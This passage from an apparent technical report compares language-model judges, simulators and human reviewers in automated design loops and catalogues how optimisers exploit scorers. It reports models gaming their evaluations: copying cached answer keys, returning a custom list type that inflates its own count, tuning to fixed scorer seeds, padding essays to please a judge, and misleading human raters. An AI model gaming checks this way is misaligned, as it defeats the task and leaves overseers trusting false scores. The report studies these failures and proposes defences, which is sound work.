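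People are too slow to score every attempt in a long loop. At three minutes each, a person would need 150 hours to judge the roughly 3,000 rockets that Simonds's trained model needed to outperform the expert. The main reason to use a language model as the judge is that it can score attempts fast enough. As with a deterministic simulator, consistent scores don't show that the scores are right.

### The case for simulators

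A simulator ignores whatever the model wrote in favour of its design, so even a fluent argument can't move the score.

Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a pilot experiment on this difference. A language model revised a website's sign-up pages for six rounds, starting from an average of 33.3 simulated sign-ups. A simulator of visitors calculated the sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps. After each round, the system kept or discarded the change based on the model's own report, the verdict of a stronger language model that had read the files and the changes, or the simulator's result, with three runs for each method.

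| Basis for the decision | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes rejected | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own report | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger language model | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| The simulator | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The model claimed an improvement in every round, so its reports were useless as a filter. The stronger model made errors in both directions. For example, it judged it harmless to put customer endorsements above the sign-up button, but the count fell by ten.

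The simulator's record is perfect because Park and Choi defined success as the simulator's own count. The language-model judge had to guess how a formula it had never seen would respond to each change. The final totals are also rough, since each version had three runs. The experiment still shows that even a careful reading of a change can predict its simulated effect poorly. When Park and Choi replaced the hidden formula with a written list of five visible requirements, such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text, the same judge made no errors.

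One of the judge's supposed mistakes looks sensible. The model had removed email confirmation for new users, and the simulator counted seven more sign-ups. The judge rejected the change because it would let in unverified accounts. A company that wanted real customers would probably agree, but the formula counted only sign-ups.

### The case for keeping people

A scoring formula contains only the requirements that someone thought to write down. People know many others, but often recall them only when they see a design that breaks one. For example, a person would probably not think to list "the roof must touch the bridge" until the self-correction loop produced a design whose roof is detached from it.

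Some requirements are also hard to write as a formula. Stewart and colleagues worked with topology optimisation, a method for deciding where to put material in a part, for instance to make it as stiff as possible for a given amount of material. They wanted a beam and a phone stand that branched like trees, but the solver has no setting for branching. The designer described the request once in words. A language model with vision then adjusted the solver's settings over four revisions, and a different language model scored the results from 1 to 5.

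For each object, six of ten runs produced at least one design that matched the preference, up to six times as many as with a version without pictures or a record of earlier attempts. For a preference like this, the target is people's opinion itself, which a simulator cannot correct.

People can also notice when the scorer has failed. In one of Wahi's early systems, a language model rewrote another model's instructions for rating software, and a script kept the version whose ratings came closest to a set of reference scores. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The rating model then returned text with no ratings, and the system filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because the reference scores clustered near the middle, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and the script kept the broken instructions. Only a human audit caught the failure. Inspecting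 winning designs also takes little effort and can reveal exploits, such as the solar-panel designs in the next section.

### A language model that graded its own essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested a revision loop in which a language model replaces the human judge. The loop started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, graded each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. A second copy then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times.

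For comparison, the researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities at $25 an hour. Each candidate first graded essays of known quality as a test. Three of them then graded each essay with the same scoring guide as the model. Nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so they couldn't reward one simply for improving on an earlier draft.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores dropped in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed well only on grammar and punctuation, where both kept rising. On depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or later declined.

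In one published example, the judge asked for deeper reflection on how an experience had shaped the writer's leadership. GPT-3.5 changed some words and added two closing sentences saying that the experience had shaped the writer's leadership. The judge raised the essay's depth score from 7 to 9. In the next round, GPT-3.5 returned almost the same essay, and the judge lowered its detail score from 9 to 7.

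Pan and colleagues also varied how much of the conversation each copy received. When writer and judge both received the last round, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones, and the gap was larger when both received the last three. When one received a single round and the other received three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the scoring guide in the same way. Scores from a third copy, which graded each essay without any history, stayed close to the human scores.

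GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and its human scores rose in the later rounds. With only 23 starting essays, a gap may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. The same model played both roles throughout, so the experiment can't show whether using a different model as judge would have helped.

Later work suggests that a fresh conversation solves only part of the problem. In one of Wahi's systems, a judge compared a model's explanations of contract defects with those of human reviewers. An optimiser rewrote the model's instructions so that every explanation opened with the judge's preferred terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent, but the model was no more precise at finding defects.

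Earlier drafts can also mislead the model that is revising them. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, one of the models most affected, became gradually less accurate as it refined its answers, while a majority vote over independent answers from the same model steadily improved.

The gap can grow much larger when the model is trained on the judge's scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the verdicts of an evaluator that had no answer key. The model's accuracy rose at first, but after much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept climbing, because the model had learnt to write wrong solutions that the evaluator would accept. Supplying the correct answers for 1 per cent of the training problems prevented the collapse.

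### Language-model judges in commercial use

Wahi's report covers ten sets of test cases, nine of them from contract and legal review. In the tenth, a language model rated software quality from 1 to 5. Wahi tuned the model's instructions on 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored, and its ratings matched theirs exactly in 80 per cent of cases. With the same instructions, exact agreement was 51.9 per cent on the full set of 54 repositories.

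The full set includes the original 15. If the judge matched 12 of those again, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41 per cent. Overfitting to the small tuning set probably explains some of this drop. Errors in the reference scores may explain part of it too, because those scores for the 39 came from another language model, which Wahi had tuned to agree with the engineers.

Four rounds of rewriting the scoring guide brought no improvement. Asking the judge to write its explanation before its score raised agreement from 42.6 to 51.9 per cent, a gain of five repositories out of 54. The new total was only three higher than with the original instructions. Wahi ran each version once, so the benefit is uncertain.

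The judge's individual errors are more informative. It rated a service 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised the code's conventional style, although the service never released memory and would eventually crash. An engineer rated the same service 1. The judge also described code as "defensive" when the code silently discarded every error.

The report's most striking scores came from runs in which the model under test could open files left over from earlier evaluations, some of which contained the expected answers. On 47 contract cases, the model scored 100 per cent by copying these answers, and 68.1 per cent after Wahi removed its access to files and tools. Across six sets of cases, runs that read the cached answers always scored 100 per cent, while clean runs scored between 35.3 and 88.9 per cent. One of the 47 cases exposed the copying because its answer key wrongly required the model to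 report an ordinary full stop as a fatal breach of contract, which no run could pass without copying the answer.

Replacing the judge would not have solved this problem, because the copied answers matched the key. A simulator loop has the same weakness if the model can read stored results or edit the scorer's files. Wahi now runs the tests in an environment without such files and includes impossible cases, where a pass would suggest cheating.

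In Wahi's system, another language model reviewed proposed changes to the instructions before the software tested them. Six changes it approved made the measured results worse, and one of them cut a pass rate from 88.9 to 33.3 per cent. This fits Park and Choi's finding that reading a change is a poor substitute for running it. All of Wahi's models came from one family, and the system isn't public, so nobody else can check how common these failures are.

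### How people get misled

Human judges have serious weaknesses too. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. One of their models answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

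| Task | Evaluators' error rate before and after training (%) | Wrong outputs they approved, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the trained model's outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests evaluators wrote.

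Even before training, the evaluators' error rate on the reading task was only a little below the 50 per cent that tossing a coin would give. Three minutes was too short to check an argument about a passage of about 5,000 tokens.

A later replication casts doubt on what caused the rise. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the original code cut the passages so short during training that most questions were unanswerable. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. With a newer model, the full passages and a prompt to reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

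*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, was published with a reply in which the original team defends the set-up. They say many companies also shorten texts in training, and that people with little time can't check long sources either. The original paper made neither point clear and presented its training as standard practice.

Although the replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, it seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. But the evaluators did make errors, whatever produced the outputs. A team that asks people to inspect a design should give them enough time and show them the drawing and the simulated behaviour without the model's argument for the design. A later section describes how to run such an inspection blind.

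### Which questions each judge can settle

A simulator can determine whether one rocket flies higher than another under the simulator's equations and test conditions. An engineer who disagrees with the result has reason to check the simulator, but neither the engineer's opinion nor a language model's should simply replace the simulated result.

People have to decide whether height is the right thing to measure and whether the formula leaves anything out. They have the final say on matters of taste, but an objection about physics, such as "those fins look far too thin", is only a reason to investigate, since good designs can look strange.

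A language model can decide whether a file meets a written list of requirements if they can be checked by reading the file, as in Park and Choi's second task. It can also flag possible omissions for a person to consider, such as the missing email confirmation. It shouldn't decide whether a change will improve performance if a simulator can test that.

Wahi's follow-up, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), recommends that studies state what their independent evaluation measures, because experts and separate tests are also sometimes wrong. Without evidence from actual flights, none of the three judges can determine whether the real rocket will reach 3,000 metres.

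## Designs that score well by exploiting the simulator

How to fix an exploit depends on which part of the scorer is at fault. If the formula lacks a requirement, the fix is to add it. If the simulator miscalculates, adding a term to the formula may not help, because that term will be calculated from the same wrong numbers. The table sorts exploits by the part that fails.

| What fails | How the score goes up | Telltale sign |
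|---|---|---|
| The formula lacks a requirement | The design gains points by violating something nobody wrote down, such as the need for roof posts | People reject the design on sight, although the simulated numbers are right |
| The numerical method | Rounding, coarse time steps or too few sample points hide a loss or create energy | The score changes with the step size or number format, or the design has features about as small as one step |
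| The simulator's range of validity | An approximation that works for ordinary designs fails for this one | The score stays the same at every step size, but a simulator with fuller physics disagrees |
| The check covers only part of the answer | The rest of the answer can be wrong or empty | Changing the unchecked part leaves the score as it was |
| The proposal can reach the scorer | Submitted code alters the calculation or reads stored answers | A separate program that receives only the finished design computes a different score |

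Simulator exploits predate language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2018) collects cases from programs that evolve designs by variation and selection. In one, a researcher rewarded simulated creatures for speed, hoping they would walk, but the program produced tall towers that fell over. In another, a program for braking aircraft applied a force so large that the simulator's number format overflowed and recorded it as zero.

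### Solar panels in mid-air

*Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (Brenner, Dorfman and Platt, May 2026), a study from Google, looked for arrangements of solar panels that collect more energy than a flat panel on the same area of roof. The search ran into two kinds of fault, one after the other. Flat panels do poorly when the sun is low. At 7 a.m. on midsummer's day in Boston, a flat panel intercepts only about a third as much direct sunlight as one that faces the sun. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues proposed an open cube, with panels on the floor and four walls, to catch more light in the morning and evening.

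In the Google study, a language model wrote programs that listed the corners of triangular panels. A simulator computed how much energy each structure would produce on 21 June in Boston, and the model revised the programs to raise that figure. The simulator divided every panel into small patches. Every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, it traced a line from the centre of each patch towards the sun and counted the patch as shaded if another panel crossed the line.

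The best designs from the first search reached about four times the flat panel's yield, with several panels hanging in mid-air. With no wall under a raised panel to block it, slanting sunlight passed below and reached other panels. The simulator computes only light, so an unsupported panel doesn't fall, and the scoring formula counted only energy, so it didn't penalise the missing supports.

Antigravity, a coding agent that the researchers used to inspect the results, identified the problem and proposed a check. The check marks every triangle that touches the ground, then every triangle that shares a corner with a marked one, and continues until it can mark no more. If any triangle is still unmarked, the design receives a heavy penalty.

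This check removed the floating panels, but it tests only for contact, not strength. Two triangles that meet at a single corner pass, though that joint might not hold a panel in the wind. Because the designs in this study consist only of panels, the check also rules out a panel on a slim steel post, which a builder might accept.

### Panels that cast no shadow

With the connectivity check in place, the search again produced very high scores. This time the designs contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacked panels less than a millimetre apart.

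In a real stack, the top panel shades the ones below. The simulator missed this shading because the line from a lower panel towards the sun met the upper panel after a very short distance, and the code failed to register the crossing. It treated both panels as sunlit and counted the same sunlight twice.

Ray tracers, programs that follow lines of light, are prone to this mistake. Rounding can place the start of a line slightly behind its own panel, which would then appear to shade itself. To prevent this, programmers often make the code ignore any crossing within a tiny distance of the start. If that distance were 1 millimetre, the simulator would treat ten panels stacked 0.1 millimetres apart as fully lit and credit them with ten times the energy of one. The simulator also traces only one line per patch, so a strip narrow enough to fall between the lines casts no shadow, but its surface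 still counts as a collector.

Brenner and colleagues added a penalty for overlapping panels but don't give its formula. They also enforced the limits of the permitted box, because some designs had panels outside it to avoid shadows. The overlap penalty discourages stacks but doesn't correct the shadow calculation, so a thin sliver that overlaps nothing could still go unnoticed.

### What remained after the repairs

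The researchers then ran new searches with different limits on the total area of panel.

| Design | Panel area relative to the base | Daily energy (mWh) | Relative to flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| Two walls and a roof | at most 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube (human design) | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| Box open to the south, with a central wall | at most 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
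| Grid of vertical and tilted walls | at most 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

With the same limit on panel area as the open cube, the best design produced 2.9 per cent more energy. The flat panel's value puts this result on the same scale as the first search. If that value stayed the same throughout the study, the gain over a flat panel fell from about 300 per cent with the exploit to 130 per cent without it, and the human design had already achieved 124 per cent. (Energies this small correspond to a base about 3.5 centimetres wide, although the study gives its dimensions in metres. The ratios don't depend on the size.)

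Even the 2.9 per cent relies on an approximation that suits flat panels better than three-dimensional ones. The simulator adds up the power from all the patches and, as Brenner and colleagues acknowledge, ignores losses from wiring cells together. Cells are often wired in series, so the same current has to flow through all of them. Suppose a sunlit cell could supply 1 amp and a shaded one 0.3 amps. If their power is calculated separately and added, they produce as much as 1.3 sunlit cells. In series, without electronics to bypass the shaded cell, the current drops to about 0.3 amps and the pair produces only as much power as 0.6 of a sunlit cell.

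On an unobstructed flat panel, every cell receives the same light, so ignoring the wiring does little harm. In a structure whose walls shade one another for much of the day, the loss could be large. The open cube has this problem too, and only a calculation that includes the wiring could show which design would lose more. Brenner and colleagues report no test in a second simulator or on a built model, so the 2.9 per cent is at most a promising lead.

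### Conditions that hold only where the computer checks them

Solutions can also exploit the evaluator in mathematics, where there is no physical world to approximate. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which language models rewrite programs and an automatic evaluator scores the results. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 problems and equalled it on 36. But the team also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve produced solutions that exploited loopholes in the evaluator.

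One loophole arises when a condition has to hold everywhere but the evaluator tests it at a limited number of points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = −sin²(10πx)

equals zero at all eleven points and passes. Between them it is negative everywhere, and at x = 0.05 it equals −1. Checking every 0.01 would expose this function, but −sin²(100πx) would pass the finer test. The model doesn't need to know where the points are. If functions that dip between them score better, a long search will tend to find some.

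To be sound, a check needs a limit on how fast the function can change. If the slope never exceeds L and the checked points are δ apart, every location is within δ/2 of a checked point, and the function can fall by at most Lδ/2 between the two. An evaluator that requires a value of at least Lδ/2 at every checked point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative. With L = 5 and δ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.25. Some valid functions will fail this test.

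Georgiev and colleagues mention the positivity loophole only briefly, but they describe how they handled similar weaknesses in individual problems. In one problem, the score was the smallest overlap between a function and a shifted copy of itself, divided by the square of the function's total area. Earlier mathematicians had proved that no function can score above 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any formula, and it always ended up with a highly irregular function for which errors in the numerical integration produced a score above this limit. Numerical integration estimates an area from sample points, so narrow spikes between the points can make the estimate badly wrong.

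The team didn't return to this problem, but they say they would now allow only step functions, which are flat except for jumps at fixed, evenly spaced places. The area under a step function is the sum of its heights times the step width. As the copy slides along, the overlap changes linearly between one whole-step shift and the next, so the minimum must occur at one of a small number of whole-step shifts. The evaluator can check all of them, leaving no gaps to exploit.

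In another problem, the score depends on where a function last changes sign. The team compared a fast evaluator that used rounded arithmetic with a slower one that used exact fractions. Rounding could make the fast evaluator, which they call "leaky", treat a slightly negative value as zero.

Another problem was to find polynomials whose smallest value around a circle is as large as possible. The evaluator sampled points on the circle, and the team rechecked the final polynomials at more points. The smallest sampled value can't be below the true minimum, so sampling errors can only make the score too high.

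### When a wrong answer earns full marks

Some evaluators compute correctly but check only part of the answer. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a simple example of this for a training experiment in which a small language model had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. An answer was correct only if every digit was right, but the evaluator checked only the last two. If the correct answer was 47193, for instance, 00093 earned the same reward of 1. Every prompt also included a wrong answer with the correct last two digits, so the model could earn the reward by copying it.

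After 20 rounds of training, the evaluator accepted 99.4 per cent of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. Correct answers earned the same reward as copied ones, but copying was presumably easier to learn than applying the rules, and each rewarded copy made further copies more likely.

In a simpler simulated problem, the outcome depended on what share of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 10 per cent were wrong, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30 per cent, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50 per cent it fell throughout.

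The researchers also audited a random sample of the accepted answers by comparing them with the truth, and adjusted the training to make the wrong ones less likely. When they audited a quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2 per cent of the model's test answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2 per cent.

Moya and colleagues also prove that the evaluator's records alone can't show whether such exploits exist. The same evaluator could accept only correct answers in one case and some wrong answers in another. The rewards depend only on the evaluator's rule, so they would be the same in both cases, and so would everything the model learns from them. No program that monitors only the rewards can tell the two cases apart.

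The researchers planted the exploit in the prompts and in the model's earlier training, so the 2.2 per cent does not measure how often models exploit evaluators in practice. The experiment also changed the model's weights, whereas the revision loops in this report do not. The argument about records still applies to those loops, because keep-best selection also depends only on scores.

### Programs that interfere with their own scoring

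AlphaEvolve can't edit its evaluator, but some of the programs it produced changed what the evaluator computed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One participant described a program that returned a custom list type with its own definition of length. The paper also mentions programs that raised their score by returning an unexpected data type.

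Suppose the evaluator awards one point for each sphere that a program places, and counts the spheres by taking the length of the list. In Python, the language these evaluators use, a programmer can define a new type of list and choose what length it returns. A list of ten spheres can then return a length of a thousand, which earns a thousand points without any change to the evaluator's code.

The remedy is to accept only plain numbers and have the evaluator count them. The solar study's format has this advantage because each design is a string of coordinates, which can still describe a floating panel but can't change the simulator's definition of a panel. The model also must not have access to the evaluator's files, as the copied answers in Wahi's contract tests showed.

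### Search, inspect, patch, repeat

Brenner and colleagues developed a routine from this experience. They run a search, have Antigravity and a human expert work together to check the winning designs for violations of physics, then patch the simulator or the formula and search again. The mathematicians in Bäuerle's study worked similarly, often starting with short experiments to expose problems before running one for several days.

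The routine clearly helps, because without it the solar study would have reported a fourfold gain. Each patch also protects every later search, which throwing out one bad design doesn't do.

Inspection removes only the exploits that someone notices. Someone looking at a picture will spot a panel floating in mid-air but can easily miss a half-millimetre gap. After several rounds of inspection, the remaining exploits will tend to be the less visible ones, so designs that look increasingly sensible are weak evidence that the scorer has become sound.

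Random inspection can also miss a rare exploit that a search is likely to find. If one design in a hundred uses some remaining exploit, as in the earlier example of a simulator bug, an inspector who examines 30 random designs has a 74 per cent chance of seeing none. A search through 200 designs, the number in some of the solar runs, has an 87 per cent chance of producing at least one. Inspecting the highest-scoring designs makes seeing an exploit more likely, but the inspector still has to recognise it.

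Automatic inspection has a similar limit. The mathematicians' interface used a language model to check for known kinds of exploit before each experiment. Participants found this useful, but exploits remained common during the searches. Bäuerle and colleagues, who built the interface, don't report how many exploits the model caught or missed.

Every patch also changes what the loop optimises. The connectivity check, meant to rule out impossible structures, also rules out panels on posts. Scores from before and after a patch aren't comparable, so a team has to rescore its baselines and earlier designs with the final version.

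A penalty may not stop the exploit, because the exploit can add more points than the penalty subtracts, as in the RocketBench trade-offs. For problems about packing shapes without overlaps, Georgiev and colleagues chose a penalty large enough that removing an overlap always improved the score. Rejecting invalid designs outright is simpler, but then the model can't tell from the score which of two invalid designs is closer to being valid.

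If a team keeps patching the simulator while the results look too good and stops once they look plausible, its expectations influence which designs are selected. People have less reason to search for errors behind a gain of 2.9 per cent over a human design than behind a gain of 300 per cent, because the smaller gain is easier to believe.

Unexpected results can also be right. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm a boundary they believed was exact in a problem about polynomials, but the search stopped short of it. When they examined the polynomials it had found, they realised they had overlooked the effect of a condition in the problem. They proposed two new inequalities, which the mathematician Tang later proved. If they had assumed the evaluator was faulty and adjusted it until the expected answer appeared, they would have missed the result.

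### Checks that catch whole classes of exploit

Some checks reject every design that breaks a general law, whichever bug it exploits, so a team can catch exploits without first discovering each one. In the overlap problem, the proven maximum of 0.411 was such a check, because any higher score had to be an error.

Conservation of energy provides a similar limit for the solar panels. Whatever their arrangement, they can't absorb more sunlight than enters the box around them. For a cube with sides of length s, the power of the sunlight that enters is

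I · s² · (|e| + |n| + u)

where I is the power of direct sunlight per square metre facing the sun, and e, n and u are the east, north and upward parts of an arrow of length one that points at the sun. A flat panel on the same base intercepts only I · s² · u and reflects some of that. Brenner and colleagues don't report this limit, but their formulas for the sun's position, intensity and reflection are enough to work it out. Over the whole of 21 June in Boston, a cube that absorbed every ray would produce about 2.6 times as much energy as the flat panel. (The paper's text gives the box only half this height, but the prompt allows a full cube, and the open cube wouldn't fit in anything lower.)

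The designs from the first search scored about 4. No structure inside the box could have produced that much energy, with or without supports, unless the researchers were using a different value for the flat panel at that stage. The floating panels therefore can't be the whole explanation, and missed shadows or panels outside the box probably contributed. An automatic comparison with the limit would have rejected these designs before anyone looked at a picture, and would have exposed an error in the optics that the connectivity check did not fix.

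The same limit helps explain why allowing four times as much panel brought no improvement in the final searches. The best design with five times the base area already produces about nine-tenths of the maximum.

But a conservation check can't detect an error that keeps the reported yield below the limit set by energy conservation. If a structure's true yield is 2.0 times the flat panel's and the simulator reports 2.3, the result still passes the check. Such an error would matter most when a design scores only slightly higher than its rivals.

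Running the simulation at a finer resolution catches a different group of errors. If halving the size of each patch makes a design's yield drop sharply, the high score came from the spacing of the lines. This test should expose slivers that fell between the lines. It won't necessarily expose the stacks, because a program that ignores crossings within 1 millimetre will do so however many lines it traces. Detecting the stacks requires changing the tolerance or using a ray tracer that handles close surfaces differently.

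Mathematics offers the strongest checks, because a result can come with a proof. AlphaEvolve found a way to place 593 equal spheres around a central one in eleven dimensions, so that all touch it and none overlap. The previous best was 592. The computed positions contain tiny overlaps from rounding, but a proof shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby if the total overlap is below roughly 10⁻²⁰.

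For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction, a second AI system wrote a proof, and a third translated it for the proof checker Lean. This worked in three dimensions, but in four the proof was too difficult for the translation system, so mathematicians had to check it by hand.

A proof removes the numerical errors, but it covers only the statement that someone chose to prove. An engineer could prove that a footbridge's deck meets its vibration limit, accounting for every rounding error, without showing that the bridge has the posts needed to hold up its roof.

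## Fitting the scorer's test cases, seeds and noise

A loop can overfit even when the scorer contains no error. Suppose the wind blows from the west in seven of the rocket team's ten recorded wind profiles. A revision that tilts the launch rail to allow for a west wind raises the average score. The simulator has calculated all ten flights correctly, and the design does fly better on average in those ten winds. But if east and west winds are equally common at the launch site, the tilt will not improve the average flight over a season.

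The next revision keeps the tilt and changes the parachute to suit two profiles with strong gusts near the ground. Each score carries a little information about the ten profiles, and that information builds up in the design with each revision. The fit can't build up this way under best-of-n sampling.

### How fast the error can grow

Overfitting can be measured as the gap between a proposal's average score on n test cases and its expected score on new cases from the same source. Assume that each case gives a score between 0 and 1. If a team writes down k candidates before it tests any of them, the largest gap among them is of the order of

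√(ln k / n)

The chance that any one average is badly wrong falls exponentially with the number of cases, n, so the number of candidates enters the formula only through its logarithm. With 1,000 cases and 100 candidates, the formula gives √(ln 100 / 1000), or about 0.07.

In a revision loop, later proposals depend on earlier scores. Suppose the loop learns only one thing per round, whether the new proposal beat the previous best. After k rounds there are 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers, and each could lead to a different final design. The formula now has to cover every design the loop might have reached, not just the k that it tested. Putting 2ᵏ in place of k gives √(k · ln 2 / n), so the worst case grows in proportion to

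√(k / n)

For the same 1,000 cases and 100 rounds, this is about 0.32. Both formulas omit constant factors, so they describe how the error grows, not its exact size.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), a paper about competition leaderboards, describes a simple attack whose gain grows at the faster rate. In a contest to guess 1,000 yes/no answers, a contestant who knows nothing about the questions submits sheets of random guesses and notes each score. The contestant reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50 per cent, then combines all the sheets by majority vote. After the reversals, an average sheet is right on only 51.3 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote scores higher because it combines these small advantages.

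| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Either method on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

A loop in which a language model revises a rocket and keeps every change that raised the score does something similar unintentionally, because it combines many small changes, some of which helped only by chance. How close it comes to the worst case depends on how many of its changes are real improvements, which can't be calculated from a formula.

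Even the slower rate gives no protection against overfitting when there are few test cases. With k = 100 candidates and n = 10 wind profiles, √(ln k / n) is 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way to consult held-out cases repeatedly during a search. Evaluators divide their cases into a training set, which the loop may examine freely, and a holdout. For each proposal, a script calculates the average score on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold that includes random noise. If the difference is below the threshold, the script returns only the training average. This indicates that the two averages are close, and the loop receives no other information about the holdout. If the difference is above the threshold, the script returns the holdout average with random noise added,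 which it can do only a fixed number of times.

The noise keeps each answer from depending much on any single held-out case. Dwork and colleagues proved that a search can then learn very little that holds only for the held-out cases. The number of proposals can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, but each one that overfits the training set uses up part of the budget, and the budget can grow only with roughly the square of that size.

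Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, is simpler. It publishes a new score only if a proposal beats the best published score by at least a fixed step, say 0.05, and it rounds the score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a step of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the published score can change only about 20 times, however long the search runs. This leaves far fewer possible sequences of answers than 2ᵏ. With a well-chosen step, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of

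(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

For 1,000 cases and 100 proposals, the Ladder's figure is 0.23, not much better than the 0.32 from √(k / n). The advantage appears in long searches. With 10,000 proposals, the Ladder's figure rises only to 0.25, while √(k / n) exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

Both methods withhold information that a language model could use to revise its work. The stent loop, for example, depends on a report of the strain in every bend, and such a report on the held-out cases would void the guarantee. A team can avoid this conflict by giving the model full reports on one set of cases and using the Ladder on a second set only to decide which proposal to keep. The second set must still be large, so this wouldn't help a team with ten recorded wind profiles.

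### When the model can read the scorer's code

A model that can read the scorer's source code doesn't have to infer the test cases from scores. In *Where Autonomy Belongs*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference this makes in two systems where coding agents improve programs over many rounds. They tested CORAL, with one agent and with four, and their own system, EvoTrias.

Ai and colleagues asked agents to write a program that removes noise from a signal. The scorer ran each program on five fixed signals and combined measures such as smoothness and tracking error into one number. In one condition, the agents could read the scorer's code, and their instructions pointed them to it. In the other, the instructions forbade reading the code and software blocked any attempt. Ai and colleagues ran each combination three times, then scored the final programs on two further sets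 of signals. One set had 25 new signals of the same five types, and the other had 20 signals with wider settings, five additional types and different kinds of noise.

| System | Original signals, code hidden → readable | New signals of the same types | New types and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, one agent | 0.664 → 0.793 | 0.646 → 0.750 | 0.639 → 0.705 |
| CORAL, four agents | 0.708 → 0.789 | 0.716 → 0.756 | 0.731 → 0.711 |
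| EvoTrias | 0.733 → 0.803 | 0.732 → 0.745 | 0.741 → 0.721 |
| Average change | +0.093 | +0.052 | +0.009 |

On average, reading the code raised the original score by 0.093, but the score on new types of signal by only 0.009. More than half of the original gain remained on new signals of the same types, so the agents had learnt something useful about those types as well as about the five particular signals. Whether the further loss on new types matters depends on the target property. For a company that will only ever filter those five types, the middle column is the relevant one.

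CORAL with one agent kept about half of its gain even on the new types, while the other two systems each scored 0.020 lower on them than with the code hidden. Those two losses may be due to chance, because three further runs of EvoTrias with the code hidden, from another experiment in the same paper, averaged 0.760 on the original signals, 0.027 above the figure in the table.

An agent in the one-agent version of CORAL, for example, wrote a filter that decides which of the five types a signal belongs to, then applies settings for that type. According to a comment in the program, the agent had tuned these settings against the scorer's fixed seeds. The program scored 0.809 on the original signals and 0.688 on the new types. For comparison, Ai and colleagues print an EvoTrias program, written with the code hidden, that estimates the noise level from each incoming signal. It scored 0.719 on the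 original signals and 0.730 on the new types.

The CORAL program also copies the last input value to the end of its output, which sets one of the scorer's penalties to zero. This exploits the scoring formula, and new signals can't expose it because Ai and colleagues scored them with the same formula. Part of the gain that survived on new signals may therefore come from exploits like this rather than from better filtering.

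In the same comparison on circle packing, the score changed by less than 1 per cent. The task is to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The answer does not have to generalise to other cases, so an arrangement that fits the scorer's one case perfectly is what the mathematicians want.

### Contest problems with private tests

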